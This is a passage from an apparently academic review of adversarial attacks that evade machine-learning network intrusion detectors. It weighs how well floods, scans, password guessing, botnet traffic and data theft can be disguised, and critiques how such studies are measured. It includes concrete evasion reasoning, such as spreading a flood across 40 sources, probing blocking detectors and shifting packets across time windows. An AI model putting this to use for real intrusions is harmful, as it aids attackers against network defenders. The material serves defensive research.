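For the two public datasets, the researchers generated the new attack on a simulated network set up to resemble the original one, so part of the drop could come from differences between the networks. The home network is better evidence because it had more than 35 real, active devices and the researchers captured both versions of the attack there.

The disguise also did little to slow the attack. In the home network, connections with several guesses lasted about 5.2 times as long as those with one. If each longer connection carried six guesses, using one guess per connection added only about 16% to the time per guess, not counting any pauses between connections. When the researchers instead trained the classifiers on single-guess connections and tested them on the longer ones, the three tree-based classifiers missed every flow, but the support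 vector machine and the neural network caught them all.

**A scan** needs one probe per port and a reply that distinguishes open ports from closed ones. The order and pace of the probes hardly matter, although the results of a slow scan may go out of date. At one probe every 15 seconds, scanning 1,000 ports takes just over four hours. When Verkerken and colleagues varied the settings of a scanning tool, detection fell from above 99% to between 57% and 71%, depending on the classifier. Some of the variants closely resembled the scans in the training data, which probably kept detection from falling further.

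**A control channel** has to carry commands to a compromised machine and results back. The messages are usually small, and the attacker often controls both directions. Debicha set out to create botnet traffic of this kind that evades detection but still performs its malicious tasks. The disguise can't delay messages too much, however. A machine that contacts its controller once an hour may not receive an order to join a flooding attack until the attack is over.

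Data theft requires the data to leave the network intact. The thief can compress the data only so much, but can send it slowly. Sending ten gigabytes takes about 13 minutes at 100 megabits per second and 22 hours at one megabit per second. The slower transfer may look more ordinary, but it gives the defender more time to find the compromised machine.

### Slowing down a flood

Floods have the least room to slow down, because most of them work by exhausting bandwidth, connection tables or some other shared resource through volume. Consider a hypothetical web server that fails at 20,000 requests per second. One source can send that many, but the detector flags it because no ordinary client sends requests so fast. At 500 requests per second the source looks benign, but the server stays up because it receives only 1/40 of the load needed to make it fail.

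To bring the server down at the slower rate, the attacker needs more sources:

number of sources = required rate / rate per source = 20,000 / 500 = 40

Ordinary traffic reduces the number of sources the attacker needs. If visitors already send 12,000 requests per second, the attacker has to add only 8,000, which takes 16 sources. Evading the detector therefore requires more machines, which rules out an attacker with only one but hardly hinders someone who controls thousands of compromised devices.

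Spreading the load also helps only against some detectors. A detector that classifies each flow separately receives 40 unremarkable records, but one that adds up all the requests reaching the server still counts 20,000 per second. The administrator will notice when the server fails, whatever the detector reports, so the main benefit of evasion may be that the defender takes longer to identify and block the sources.

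Other denial-of-service attacks need little volume because they occupy the server's connections for a long time. On average,

open connections = new connections per second × seconds each stays open

If a server can hold 1,000 connections and the attacker keeps each one open for 100 seconds, ten new connections per second are enough to fill it. The attacker has little reason to send data quickly, but would have to open connections more often if they were shorter. Verkerken and colleagues tested six variants of a tool for this kind of slow attack. All five classifiers had detected at least 99.9% of the original version's flows, but none detected any flow from the variants. These detection rates do not show how many of the variants would have made a server unavailable.

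The same gap affects an older result on a SYN flood, which sends a server large numbers of requests to open connections. *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (Alatwi and Morisset, 2021) describes a tool by Aiken and Scott-Hayward that cut detection from 100% to 0% by altering the flood's packet rate, payload size and two-way traffic. The damage depends heavily on the packet rate, so the drop in detection alone doesn't show that a harmful flood went undetected.

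### When the altered record is no longer an attack

In a feature-space experiment, an altered record keeps its original label. If an attack changes the flood's rate from 20,000 to 500 requests per second, the record is still labeled denial of service, and the experiment counts a "benign" classification as an error. But one client sending 500 requests per second would not bring down this server, so "benign" may be the correct label for the traffic that the altered record describes.

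In *A Critique on the (Mis)Use of Feature-Space Attacks for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Catillo, Pecchia and colleagues (2025) applied two popular feature-space attacks to normal and denial-of-service traffic. They argue that the resulting misclassifications may occur because the attacks distorted the traffic classes, not because the detector has real weaknesses. They present the results as an initial warning and urge extreme caution about conclusions that other studies have drawn from such attacks.

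This can happen without extreme changes. At the largest budget that Zaro considers plausible, a typical feature changes by a factor of about 1.9. Dividing the flood's rate by 1.9 leaves about 10,500 requests per second, which the example server can handle.

However, distortion cannot explain every misclassification. Whether a label still fits depends on what the defender is trying to catch as well as on what the traffic does. If the slow flow is one of 40 in a coordinated flood, labelling it benign is a mistake, even though it would do no damage alone. A defender also wants to detect password guessing before a guess succeeds.

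Verkerken and colleagues measured one case in which edited records misrepresented an attack. They edited records of single-guess connections to imitate six-guess ones, multiplying packets and bytes by six and updating the dependent features to keep the records consistent. They also made the opposite edit. The support vector machine and the neural network detected the edited records as reliably as the real attack. The three tree-based classifiers detected none of the edited records, although they caught practically all the real traffic. The real six-guess connections had only about 60% more forward packets than the single-guess ones, at least partly because all the guesses on a connection share its set-up. An experiment that used the edited records would have reported an evasion that the real attack did not achieve.

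This problem also affects adversarial training, a defence that adds altered attacks, labelled as attacks, to a detector's training data. If the alterations have made the attacks harmless, the detector may learn to raise alarms about harmless traffic. In *Detection of Adversarial Examples by Adversarial Training*, Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2025) applied one feature-space and one packet-level attack to normal and denial-of-service traffic from a controlled testbed. They call adversarial training with feature-space examples questionable, especially when the real threat alters packets. Verkerken and colleagues had better results training on real traffic. After they added flows from a modified attack to the training data, the classifiers detected more than 99.9% of other flows with the same modification, with no loss of performance elsewhere. They warn that one round of training cannot cover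 every variant.

The Sannio group had already tried a more realistic attack in *Towards realistic problem-space adversarial attacks against machine learning in network intrusion detection* (2024). According to Verkerken and colleagues, the attack added delays through the attacking machine's network settings. The delays therefore affected a live exchange rather than a recording. However, the method requires administrator rights and slows everything the machine exchanges with the target, including legitimate traffic.

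Verkerken and colleagues tested a similar approach on password guessing, using 24 combinations of delay, packet loss, corruption and duplication. One of ten classifiers missed the attack completely, while the other nine detected between 72.9% and 99.3% of it. Changing how the tool used its connections had been far more effective and needed no special rights.

### Whether researchers measure the harm

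A survey by He and colleagues in *IEEE Communications Surveys & Tutorials* found that researchers had not comprehensively evaluated whether the examples altered by existing attacks were still malicious. elShehaby and Matrawy limited their 2026 review to papers from 2022 onwards partly to find out whether this had changed, and they still consider evasion attacks impractical.

One obstacle is how researchers obtain their data. Verkerken and colleagues examined 201 papers on attacks against intrusion detectors and found only 12 that collected original traffic from a real network. Most of the others started from recorded traffic, which no longer has a server to damage.

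Without a target to test the attack on, researchers have to argue that it would still work, often by saying that they didn't change its essential features. IDSGAN, an early method that uses a neural network to generate evasive records, was supposed to preserve the features that define each type of attack, such as time-based features for denial of service. It reduced detection on NSL-KDD from about 70% to 1%, but Alatwi and Morisset point out that it altered two of the features it should have preserved.

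Recent methods apply stricter rules, but following them does not show that the attack still works. Koungni, Siracusa and Doriguzzi-Corin (2025), in *CPAD*, separate features that may change from those that may not, and return every altered record to a permitted range. They describe the resulting brute-force, denial-of-service and botnet samples as functional because they meet these constraints. Bushur (2026), in *Evaluating Traffic Reshaping Attacks Against Machine-Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, goes further and changes the timing of the packets themselves, in floods and other attacks, but judges the result by how well detectors classify it.

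Research on cars has come somewhat closer to testing the effect of altered attacks. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (2025) uses a separate experiment to check whether these attacks keep their goal, comparing the shapes of the original and altered signals. This measure is indirect, since a similar signal might not make the vehicle respond in the same way, but it examines the part of the message that is meant to affect the car.

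The studies from 2025 and 2026 strengthen the case that altered attacks could work, but their evidence is still mostly about detection. A direct test would run the attack against a disposable target and record the outcome.

| Attack | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|
| Exploit delivery | The target carries out a harmless test action that only the exploit could trigger |
| Flood | The share of ordinary requests that the server fails to answer, and the delay for the rest |
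| Password guessing | The number of completed guesses, and whether the attack finds a password planted in its list |
| Scan | The share of open ports that it identifies correctly |
| Control channel | The share of commands carried out, and how late |
| Data theft | The share of the data that arrives intact, and how long it takes |

The researchers should run the unaltered attack first. Otherwise they might blame the disguise for a failure that has another cause, as could easily happen with the faulty version of Hulk in CIC-IDS2017. They should also record what the disguise requires, such as extra machines or days of waiting.

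Suitable test networks exist. *Federated Cybersecurity Testbed as a Service (FCTaaS)* (2026) describes a denial-of-service case study on a model water system. Traffic passes through Suricata, an open-source detector that can also block packets, while another system monitors resource use. Researchers can see whether Suricata detects or blocks the attack and how much strain Suricata is under. To test evasion, they would also have to record whether the water system kept working.

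The detector's verdict and the attack's outcome must come from the same run, because separate averages can mislead. Suppose 60 of 100 altered attacks evade the detector and 50 succeed. The number that do both could be anywhere from 10 to 50. If the slowest floods evade the detector and the fastest do the damage, the true number will be near 10.

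## Attackers rarely see the detector's verdict

An attacker may find changes to real traffic that survive feature extraction and leave the attack working, but still not know whether the detector will label the altered traffic benign. The attacker could test several versions if the detector's verdicts were visible, but alerts normally go only to the security administrator's console.

Apruzzese and colleagues consider an attacker who already controls a computer inside the network and wants to use the detector as an oracle. The attacker has to send test traffic without setting off the organisation's other defences, and then learn how the detector classified it. Even unlimited unnoticed queries are useless without these classifications, and the attacker may be caught while collecting them.

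Researchers have often assumed that attackers face neither problem. In a survey of the literature up to March 2021, Apruzzese and colleagues found that papers in which the attacker uses the detector as an oracle always assumed complete feedback. Several also allowed unlimited queries.

### Searching with scores or labels

In a score-based attack, the attacker reads the classifier's numerical output. If a flow scores 0.83 for maliciousness and a slightly longer pause lowers the score to 0.81, the attacker knows that longer pauses help. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the label, which is "malicious" in both cases, so the same test doesn't show whether longer pauses help.

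Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, showed how to estimate a useful direction from labels alone. The attack works at the boundary between the two classes, where even small changes can alter the label. In simplified form, it tries n small random changes u₁ to uₙ and computes

g = (1/n) · (s₁u₁ + s₂u₂ + … + sₙuₙ)

where sᵢ is +1 if change uᵢ gives a benign label and −1 if it gives a malicious one. Take a flow with two adjustable quantities, pause length and padding. If a longer pause or less padding gives "benign" and a shorter pause or more padding gives "malicious", the average is (0.5, −0.5). The attack should therefore lengthen the pause and reduce the padding. It takes a step in that direction, returns to the boundary and repeats the process. The method needs a correct label for every test.

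### What silence means

An attacker who sees no reaction to a test flow cannot conclude that the detector classified it as benign. The detector may have logged an alert that nobody will read, or the alert may be waiting for review. The administrator may also have noticed the attacker and decided to keep watching.

Suppose the detector flags half of an attacker's test flows, and administrators visibly react to one in ten flagged flows within a day. Out of 100 test flows, 50 pass as benign and 45 raise alerts without a visible reaction. If the attacker sees no reaction to a flow within a day, the chance that it passed is therefore 50 / 95, or 53%, barely more than the 50% chance before the wait. If the system immediately blocked 95% of flagged flows, the chance that an unblocked flow had passed would be 50 / 52.5, or 95%.

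A visible reaction can be ambiguous too. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that the attacker may have to wait for a reaction until a person has reviewed the alerts and introduced a policy against the traffic. If the attacker sends a query every ten minutes and loses access after two days, any of 288 queries could be responsible. A different security tool could also have cut off access.

### The cost of asking

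Apruzzese and colleagues expect a careful attacker to send few queries and space them out, because a burst of unusual traffic can trigger even simple statistical alarms. At one query every ten minutes, 1,000 queries take about seven days. If the detector flags half of them, they produce about 72 alerts a day.

Flagged queries cost an attacker more than unflagged ones. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, express the total cost as

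cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the additional cost of one that the classifier flags. They measured existing decision-based attacks on an image classifier. HopSkipJumpAttack needed a median of 1,752 queries to reach a given size of change, and the classifier flagged 953 of them. An older method, Boundary Attack, needed 4,555, of which the classifier flagged 84%. Many queries get flagged because these methods search along the boundary, where roughly half of all small changes fall on the wrong side.

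An attacker can reduce the number of flagged queries by sending more queries in total. Suppose an attacker wants the shortest pause that evades detection and has 64 lengths to choose from. Halving the range each time takes six queries, and the detector flags about three. Starting with the longest pause and shortening it one step at a time takes about 32 queries on average, but the detector flags only the last. If each query counts as 1 (c₀) and each flagged query adds 100 (c_flagged), the first search totals about 306 and the second about 132. But at one query every ten minutes, the second search takes more than five hours, compared with one hour for the first.

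Debenedetti and colleagues used this idea to cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, but their variant of HopSkipJumpAttack made 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged queries as the original. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) divides the search range according to the relative costs of the two kinds of query, instead of halving it or moving one step at a time. This reduced the total cost by up to 40% in some settings.

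Both teams tested image classifiers, so their query counts do not carry over directly to intrusion detection. A flow has far fewer features than an image has pixels, which should make the search easier, but the attacker cannot set those features freely. Some attacks on detectors need few queries. Apruzzese and colleagues discuss a 2019 attack that evaded botnet detectors almost 80% of the time after dozens of queries, which they considered too few to make security staff investigate. That attack still assumed that the attacker could see the detector's answers.

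Defenders can also look for an attacker's search for an evasive input, since its queries tend to resemble one another. The thesis *Deep Neural Mobile Networking* (2020) tested such a defence on neural-network intrusion detectors. It detected 70% of attacks on average in one scenario and 60% in another, but reduced the attacks' success rates by only about 12% and 9%. Some attacks may have found an evasive input before the defence detected them. According to the thesis, attackers could also mix unrelated traffic with their queries to fill the defence's memory of recent inputs.

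### Reading the logs or buying the product

Apruzzese and colleagues identify three situations in which an attacker could observe the detector's output. In one, the attacker has access to the detector's logs or console, which would reveal the verdicts directly. To get that access, the attacker would have to break into a system that normally only administrators can use. Querying the detector makes most sense for an attacker who can read the alerts but not hide them, for example with an analyst's stolen password.

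An attacker could also test attacks privately on a copy of the target's commercial detector, sending unlimited queries without alerting the target. But the attacker would first have to find out which product the target uses, buy it, and build a network similar to the target's. Even then, the target's own settings might make its detector behave differently. Apruzzese and colleagues consider this approach feasible only for skilled and highly motivated attackers.

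Researchers who attacked the phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser benefited from having their own copy. The filter ran on each user's computer, so they could visit as many test pages as they liked and see which ones triggered a warning. They worked out the model's type, parameters and most important features, then disguised a phishing page so that its malicious score fell from 0.99 to 0.45. An organisation's intrusion detector usually runs on a protected machine, where outsiders cannot experiment like this.

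### Detectors that block traffic

Automatic blocking is the most important exception to the claim that attackers get no feedback. If a system blocks traffic that the detector flags, an attacker can send test traffic from a compromised machine to an outside computer and see whether it arrives. This reveals the detector's label for the traffic but not its score. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that automatic blocking is common in modern networks.

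Attackers can see the verdict when the detector is an internet censor, because blocking a connection reveals the censor's decision. *Amoeba* used only whether each flow got through, and it evaded the censors' classifiers about 94% of the time on average. It assumed that the user had many machines with different addresses on both sides of the censor's gateway and could reliably infer each decision. *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of signal against intrusion detectors. Against one of them, the attack reached 88.9% of its final success rate with 1,000 probes.

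A missing reply may mean that the detector blocked the traffic, but a firewall rule, a lost packet or an overloaded server could also cause it. The attacker also has to know that the blocking depends on the detector's verdict and applies to the type of traffic they are testing. Even then, Apruzzese and colleagues expect the attacker to gain only partial knowledge and risk triggering further alerts.

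Flow records can also delay the verdict. If the extractor sends a record to the classifier only after the connection ends or a timer runs out, the system cannot block that connection before then. The attacker may see the effect only when a later connection fails. Systems that classify a flow after its first few packets can respond sooner.

False alarms give defenders a reason not to block automatically. In the earlier example of a detector that raised 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones, acting on every alert would interrupt more legitimate connections than attacks. A defender might therefore block only the flows with the highest scores and send the other alerts to an administrator. An attacker whose traffic got through would then know only that its score was below the blocking threshold, and could not tell whether it had raised an alert.

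The feedback objection is therefore strong against attacks on a detector that only raises alerts, but much weaker when the system promptly blocks what the detector flags.

### Guessing the features

An attacker without feedback can guess which features the detector uses. Apruzzese and colleagues think experts can often guess some of them, because intrusion detectors analyse similar data and their feature sets overlap. They describe an attack by Aiken and Scott-Hayward that needed no other knowledge of the detector and lowered its detection rate from 99.9% to 70%. Alatwi and Morisset report a fall from 100% to 0% for the same work.

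An attacker who knows that a detector uses flow duration cannot tell from that alone whether to make flows longer or shorter. elShehaby and Matrawy warn that blind changes can make malicious traffic easier to detect. Even a correct guess helps little if the detector relies on features that attackers find hard to change.

### Training a surrogate

An attacker can use a surrogate model to estimate which way to change each feature, but if they cannot see the detector's outputs, they need another source of labelled data to train the surrogate. Public datasets are easy to obtain, but their traffic, features and extractor settings may differ from the target's.

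The best substitute for the detector's verdicts would be its training data. Apruzzese and colleagues consider this data hard to get, because an organisation that builds its own detector can keep it on a protected machine, and a commercial supplier keeps it on its own network. Adv-Bot, an attack on botnet detectors, assumed access to half of the target's training data. elShehaby and Matrawy consider this unrealistic for an attacker who can only monitor some network traffic.

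Even a surrogate trained on other data may be good enough, since *Amoeba*'s altered flows often worked against other classifiers with similar designs. But an attacker who relies on a surrogate cannot check which changes will evade the real detector. If each altered flow has an 80% chance of evading it and an intrusion needs five flows, the chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, assuming the outcomes are independent. They may not be, since similar flows are likely to succeed or fail together.

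A low success rate will not deter every attacker. An attacker targeting one organisation may have only one good chance, but a criminal group that attacks thousands of networks can accept many failures. The group might also learn which methods keep its software in place longest before defenders remove it, although this feedback would come slowly and reflect many defences besides the detector.

### Reading side channels

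Side channels are indirect signs of what a system is doing, such as how long it takes to respond. In *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025) used them to look for traffic features that affect a detector whose output they did not read. They made small random changes to traffic and recorded response time, processor use, memory use, dropped packets and processing delay. They then used a statistical method to locate sudden shifts in each measurement and ran further tests to look for traffic features that could explain the shifts.

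Using the analysis, the researchers selected flow duration, byte rate, packet rate and total packets. After they changed these features, the accuracy of a random forest trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 fell from 99.25% to 48%, and the share of attacks it detected fell from 97% to 44%. They also trained an anomaly detector to find the altered traffic, but it caught only 16% of it.

These results do not show that an outsider could do the same. Processor and memory readings come from the machine that runs the detector, and an attacker who can read them already has unusual access. Response times are easier to measure, but a detector that receives a copy of the traffic does not delay the original packets, so a slow reply would normally come from the server or the network. Timing would reveal more about a detector that all traffic must pass through, especially one that slows suspicious flows.

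The indicators also measure workload rather than the detector's verdicts. Almost any network device has to do more processing when it receives more packets and bytes per second, so these features could affect processor use and delays even if the classifier ignored them. A random forest does about the same amount of work for a benign flow as for a malicious one. A useful control would change other features by the same amount and test whether detection fell less.

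As published, the final attack adds a fixed amount to each selected feature. Packet rate depends on total packets and duration, so changing all three separately can produce an impossible record. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, fell from 97% to 48% under the attack. The detector therefore raised many false alarms on benign traffic, which do not help an attacker hide. The test covered only one classifier and one dataset.

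elShehaby and Matrawy regard side channels as one of the more practical routes to evasion, but note that the readings vary with network load and hardware. Collecting enough of them also requires long access to the network, which increases the risk of discovery. Other researchers nevertheless take the possibility seriously enough to design defences around it. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) assumes an attacker who may infer feedback from a system's responsiveness and delays.

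### When the detector changes

What an attacker learns about a detector may soon be out of date, because organisations retrain models as traffic changes. elShehaby and Matrawy tested the effect of retraining using CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a dataset whose files are divided by day. They trained a neural network with two hidden layers, a convolutional network and a linear support vector machine, then retrained them each day on a random sample of old and new traffic, without adding altered examples.

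The researchers assumed the attacker had full knowledge of each model on day n. They used that knowledge to compute changes with FGSM, PGD and BIM, then applied the changes on the same day and after one and two rounds of retraining. The table shows the results for PGD.

| Detector | Measure | Before attack | Day n | Day n+1 | Day n+2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Accuracy | 99.7% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 92.9% |
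| Neural network | Attacks detected | 100% | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% |
| Convolutional network | Accuracy | 99.7% | 58.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Convolutional network | Attacks detected | 100% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| Support vector machine | Accuracy | 99.8% | 15.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Support vector machine | Attacks detected | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

After a single retraining, accuracy was at least 93% for every combination of model and attack. But accuracy doesn't separate missed attacks from false alarms, and the researchers altered the whole test set, including benign flows. Most of the convolutional network's errors on day n were false alarms, and it still detected 92% of attacks. The ordinary neural network was more vulnerable to evasion. Even after retraining, it missed about 10% of attacks on day n+1 and 14% on day n+2, compared with almost none before the adversarial attack.

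elShehaby and Matrawy chose a powerful attacker and a simple form of retraining on purpose. If basic retraining weakens an attack based on full knowledge of the model, they argue, it should also help against attackers who know less. However, the experiment covered only three days of one dataset, and the attacks edited feature vectors instead of packets. It also assumed that the attacker needed at least a day to act. Someone who could prepare and use the changes on day n would face the original model.

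The large recovery is surprising because yesterday's detector should be an excellent surrogate for today's. The support vector machine returned exactly to its original figures under all three attacks. In a linear model, changes crafted against the old weights lose their effect only if the new weights differ substantially in the directions the attack used. One possible reason is that the dataset's creators staged different attacks on different days, so each retraining may have changed the models more than a day of ordinary traffic would. The experiment also does not separate the effect of new data from the effect of retraining itself.

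Retraining does not always help the defender. elShehaby and Matrawy note that an update can make a model misclassify altered traffic that it previously detected, and they do not expect updates to much affect blind changes such as random padding. An attacker inside the network might also influence the new training data by generating traffic, though Apruzzese and colleagues point out that the attacker could not be sure the organisation would use that traffic.

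Frequent updates most hinder an attacker who has to gather information slowly. If the owner retrains the detector daily, an attacker who spreads 1,000 queries over seven days would test about seven versions of it. The early answers would remain useful only if the decision boundary moved little from one version to the next.

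## How far attacks that alter real packets meet the objections

Some attacks change the packets themselves and let the extractor recompute the features. This settles two of the objections, because the recomputed features are always consistent with one another and already reflect any side effects of the changes when the classifier labels the flow. But the attack may still require control over packets the attacker does not send or information an outsider would not have, and the altered traffic may no longer achieve its purpose at the target.

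### Early attempts

Aiken and Scott-Hayward's 2019 attack, an altered SYN flood, required only a guess at which features the detector used. But Apruzzese and colleagues report that the detector still flagged 70% of the flows. If so, an administrator would have little doubt that an attack was under way. The two early botnet attacks needed more information. Wu and co-authors' 2019 attack relied on seeing the detector's output, and Adv-Bot, from 2023, relied on having half of the detector's training data.

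In 2024, Apruzzese and co-authors tested an attacker who lacked this kind of help and padded packets at random. They found that the padding could make malicious flows easier to detect.

### Searching for traffic that resembles a target

The attack by Han and colleagues needs neither the detector's outputs nor its training data. It derives its target vector from a sample of benign traffic, then searches for altered traffic whose features are close to it. The search can change the timing of the attacker's packets and insert extra ones that the victim will ignore, but it never removes or reorders the originals. In the main tests, the attack could add at most one packet for every two originals and take up to five times as long as the original traffic.

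The researchers mainly attacked Kitsune, a research detector that gives every packet an anomaly score. The table shows the share of originally detected attack packets that passed as benign after being altered. An attacker who knew none of Kitsune's features used other features common in intrusion detection.

| Attack | All features known | Half known | None known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 99.4% | 98.8% | 83.5% |
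| Fuzzing (sending unusual inputs to find flaws) | 98.7% | 98.6% | 82.7% |
| Port scan | 97.7% | 72.7% | 35.6% |
| SSDP flood | 78.5% | 68.8% | 53.2% |
| Password guessing | 71.8% | 52.4% | 49.5% |
| Distributed denial of service | 55.9% | 41.2% | 33.1% |

An attacker can therefore sometimes succeed without knowing the target's features, though much less reliably for a port scan than for botnet traffic. But the benign sample apparently came from the same datasets as Kitsune's training data. An outsider would have to collect benign traffic elsewhere, and it might resemble the target's traffic less closely.

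The attack also worked on detectors that used CICFlowMeter's features. When the attacker knew those features, the attack evaded detection 31% to 85% of the time on botnet traffic and 26% to 50% of the time on distributed denial of service traffic, depending on the classifier.

A high evasion rate per packet does not necessarily hide the intrusion. The botnet test contained 8,079 malicious packets, of which Kitsune originally detected about 92%. If 99.4% of those evade detection, about 43 still raise alerts, and one may be enough to prompt an investigation.

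Han and colleagues also tested whether the altered attacks still worked, which few others have done. They replayed the original and altered traffic in small test networks built from virtual machines. In the botnet case, for example, they checked whether a scan still found the same eight open devices. All six altered attacks had the same final effect as the originals.

The floods delivered less traffic per second, which the researchers accepted because the slowdown stayed within the time limit. But a flood that takes five times as long runs at about a fifth of its original rate, which a stronger server than the one tested might withstand. The replays measured the attack's effect, while the evasion rates came from separate experiments.

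The attack was weaker when the defender removed the features it exploited most. When Han and colleagues dropped 20% of the features and retrained the detector, the evasion rate fell by more than 50% in most cases, and the F1 score on ordinary traffic changed by no more than 5%. Adversarial training helped much less.

### Solving for the packets

Searching for the nearest traffic can produce packets that miss the target. Jin and Apostolaki (2024), in *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS*, instead used a solver, a program that finds values meeting a set of conditions or proves that none exist. Their tool, PANTS, computes an evasive feature vector with a standard method such as PGD. It then ranks the features by importance to the classifier and adds them one at a time to the solver's conditions, which also cover what the attacker can change and what a valid connection requires.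 If a new feature makes the problem unsolvable, PANTS drops that feature and tries the next.

In the example flow, suppose the target is a forward mean of 80 bytes, a forward maximum of 200 bytes and a byte rate of 381 bytes per second. The client may pad its requests and add delays of up to 20% of the flow's duration, or 0.42 seconds. Padding the first request would raise the maximum above 200, but the solver can pad the second request from 100 to 200 bytes, which makes the forward mean 400 / 5 = 80 bytes. The flow now carries 900 bytes, so about 0.26 seconds of extra delay brings the byte rate back to 381.

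If the mean gap between packets also has to stay at 0.26 seconds, no solution exists, because the longer flow raises the mean gap to 0.30. PANTS would drop this requirement if the mean gap were the least important of the four features. It would then extract the features of the new packets and check whether the classifier still mislabels them, since the dropped feature might have been essential.

In tests on three traffic classifiers, PANTS had a median success rate of 35.3%, which was 70% higher than the rate for *Amoeba* and twice that of BAP, a method that alters packets using the classifier's gradient. Its success rate was much higher, from 81.1% to 99.8% for three kinds of neural network, in an example where an app developer disguises traffic as a real-time application, such as an online game, to get a faster route.

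PANTS is strong evidence that classifiers can fail on traffic an attacker could send, but it requires full access to the model. That is reasonable because Jin and Apostolaki designed it for network operators testing their own classifiers. An outside attacker could not use it in the same way.

The solver also relies on rules about what the traffic must still achieve. Limiting added delay to 20% may keep a video call usable, but it does not show that an exploit works. In Jin and Apostolaki's worked example, the server's packet keeps its recorded size and timing. If a live server responded differently to the padded request, the solution might no longer produce the intended features.

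### Learning from what gets through

Liu and colleagues' NetMasquerade attack learns from blocked traffic. They designed it for a detector on the victim's incoming link that drops malicious flows and forwards the rest. The attacker sends probes with the packet sizes and timing of the planned attack but without its harmful content. A reply means the detector let the probe through.

NetMasquerade uses a neural network trained on more than a million flows of public internet traffic to generate plausible packet sizes and gaps between packets. A reinforcement-learning program then chooses which gaps to change and where to insert extra packets, using the probes as feedback. It makes at most ten changes to a flow and does not alter the original packets' content.

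Liu and colleagues tested 12 kinds of attack traffic on six research detectors. On average, 96.65% of malicious flows evaded detection. The average for each detector ranged from 91.8% for Kitsune to 98.8% for Whisper, which analyses frequency patterns in traffic. The lowest single result was 74.8%, for spam against a neural network that used CICFlowMeter features. Random timing changes to the same number of packets evaded the detectors 11% to 22% of the time on average, so most of the success came from choosing the changes well.

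In the same comparison, the average success rate of Han and colleagues' attack ranged from 27% to 58% against the five detectors whose features the attacker did not know. NetMasquerade did better, but it had to probe the detectors. Against one detector, it reached 35.6% of its final success rate after 200 probes and 70.4% after 500. It still worked when 5% of the answers to its probes were wrong, though its success rate fell by an average of 6.3 percentage points.

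NetMasquerade also evaded detectors protected by BARS, a defence that guarantees that the label will not change when the features change by less than a certified amount. The inserted packets changed the features by more than that amount, so the guarantee did not apply.

The feedback assumption fits some of the six detectors better than others. With CICFlowMeter, the server has normally replied before the flow's record reaches the classifier, so a reply would not show that the detector had classified the probe as benign. An aggressive defender might also block the attacker's address, which would stop further probes. Liu and colleagues assume the defender drops individual flows instead, because an address may also serve many legitimate users.

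The evidence that the altered attacks still work is indirect. For floods, the researchers penalised changes that lowered the sending rate and found that the distribution of bandwidth barely changed. This is a better check than measuring detection alone, but they did not measure whether a server failed. For attacks that depend on payloads, they relied on leaving the original content unchanged to keep the attacks working.

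NetMasquerade and the attack by Han and colleagues both insert packets that the detector counts but the victim ignores. A device that removed such packets before the detector computed its features would undo part of the disguise. This is an example of the preprocessing constraint that Pierazzi and colleagues describe. The two teams tested only defences that changed the model or its features, so their results do not show how well the attacks would work against such filtering.

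### Moving packets between time windows

Ennaji and colleagues' phantom-state attack does not use probes, a surrogate model or samples of benign traffic. It targets industrial detectors that divide each flow into fixed time windows and compute features for each window. The attack changes the timing of packets just enough to move them across the nearest window boundary.

In the example flow, the client sends its FIN at 2.00 seconds. With two-second windows, the first six packets fall in the first window and the last three in the second. If the client sends its FIN 0.01 seconds earlier, the second window contains two packets instead of three, and the time between its first and last packets drops from 0.10 to 0.05 seconds. Moving one packet by 0.01 seconds therefore changes two of the second window's features considerably.

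The researchers computed five features for each window of recorded traffic. They moved each packet in time by no more than the normal variation in its own flow's timing or a fixed maximum, whichever was smaller. The table shows the share of originally detected attack windows that evaded detection after the packets were moved, with the maximum set to one second. ToN-IoT and DataSense are datasets of traffic from industrial and household devices.

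| Dataset and attack | Random forest | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataSense, distributed denial of service | 86.7% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| DataSense, denial of service | 79.4% | 91.4% | 81.1% |
| DataSense, reconnaissance | 5.7% | 61.4% | 7.0% |
| ToN-IoT, backdoor | 22.5% | 23.5% | 17.0% |
| ToN-IoT, ransomware | 6.1% | 40.7% | 5.6% |
| ToN-IoT, scanning | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| ToN-IoT, distributed denial of service | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

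The two denial-of-service attacks in DataSense hold connections open with few packets, so shifting one or two packets can substantially change a window or even empty it. An empty window produces no record, which accounts for part of the measured success. But the packets have moved into a neighbouring window, where the detector might still flag them.

Larger timing shifts are also easier to detect. In a test on backdoor traffic, a check for unexpected packet timing missed 92.2% of altered traffic when the maximum shift was 0.1 seconds, but only 34.3% when it was one second.

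The attack needs no feedback, but it assumes the attacker can estimate the length and starting time of the detector's windows. It also moves some packets earlier, which is possible on a live network only if they are ready to send. Ennaji and colleagues contrast their method with *TANTRA*, which also changes only timing but imitates the gaps between benign packets. *TANTRA* evaded three detectors 99.99% of the time on average, but the attacker first had to record benign traffic on the target network.

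### Attacking without seeing the rest of the flow

Methods that start from a recorded flow can use later packets to choose changes to earlier ones. *NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) measures how much this helps. Its system disguises blocked traffic as traffic from a particular permitted application to evade an internet censor that examines the first 30 packets. The system learns from surrogate classifiers and sends no queries to the censor.

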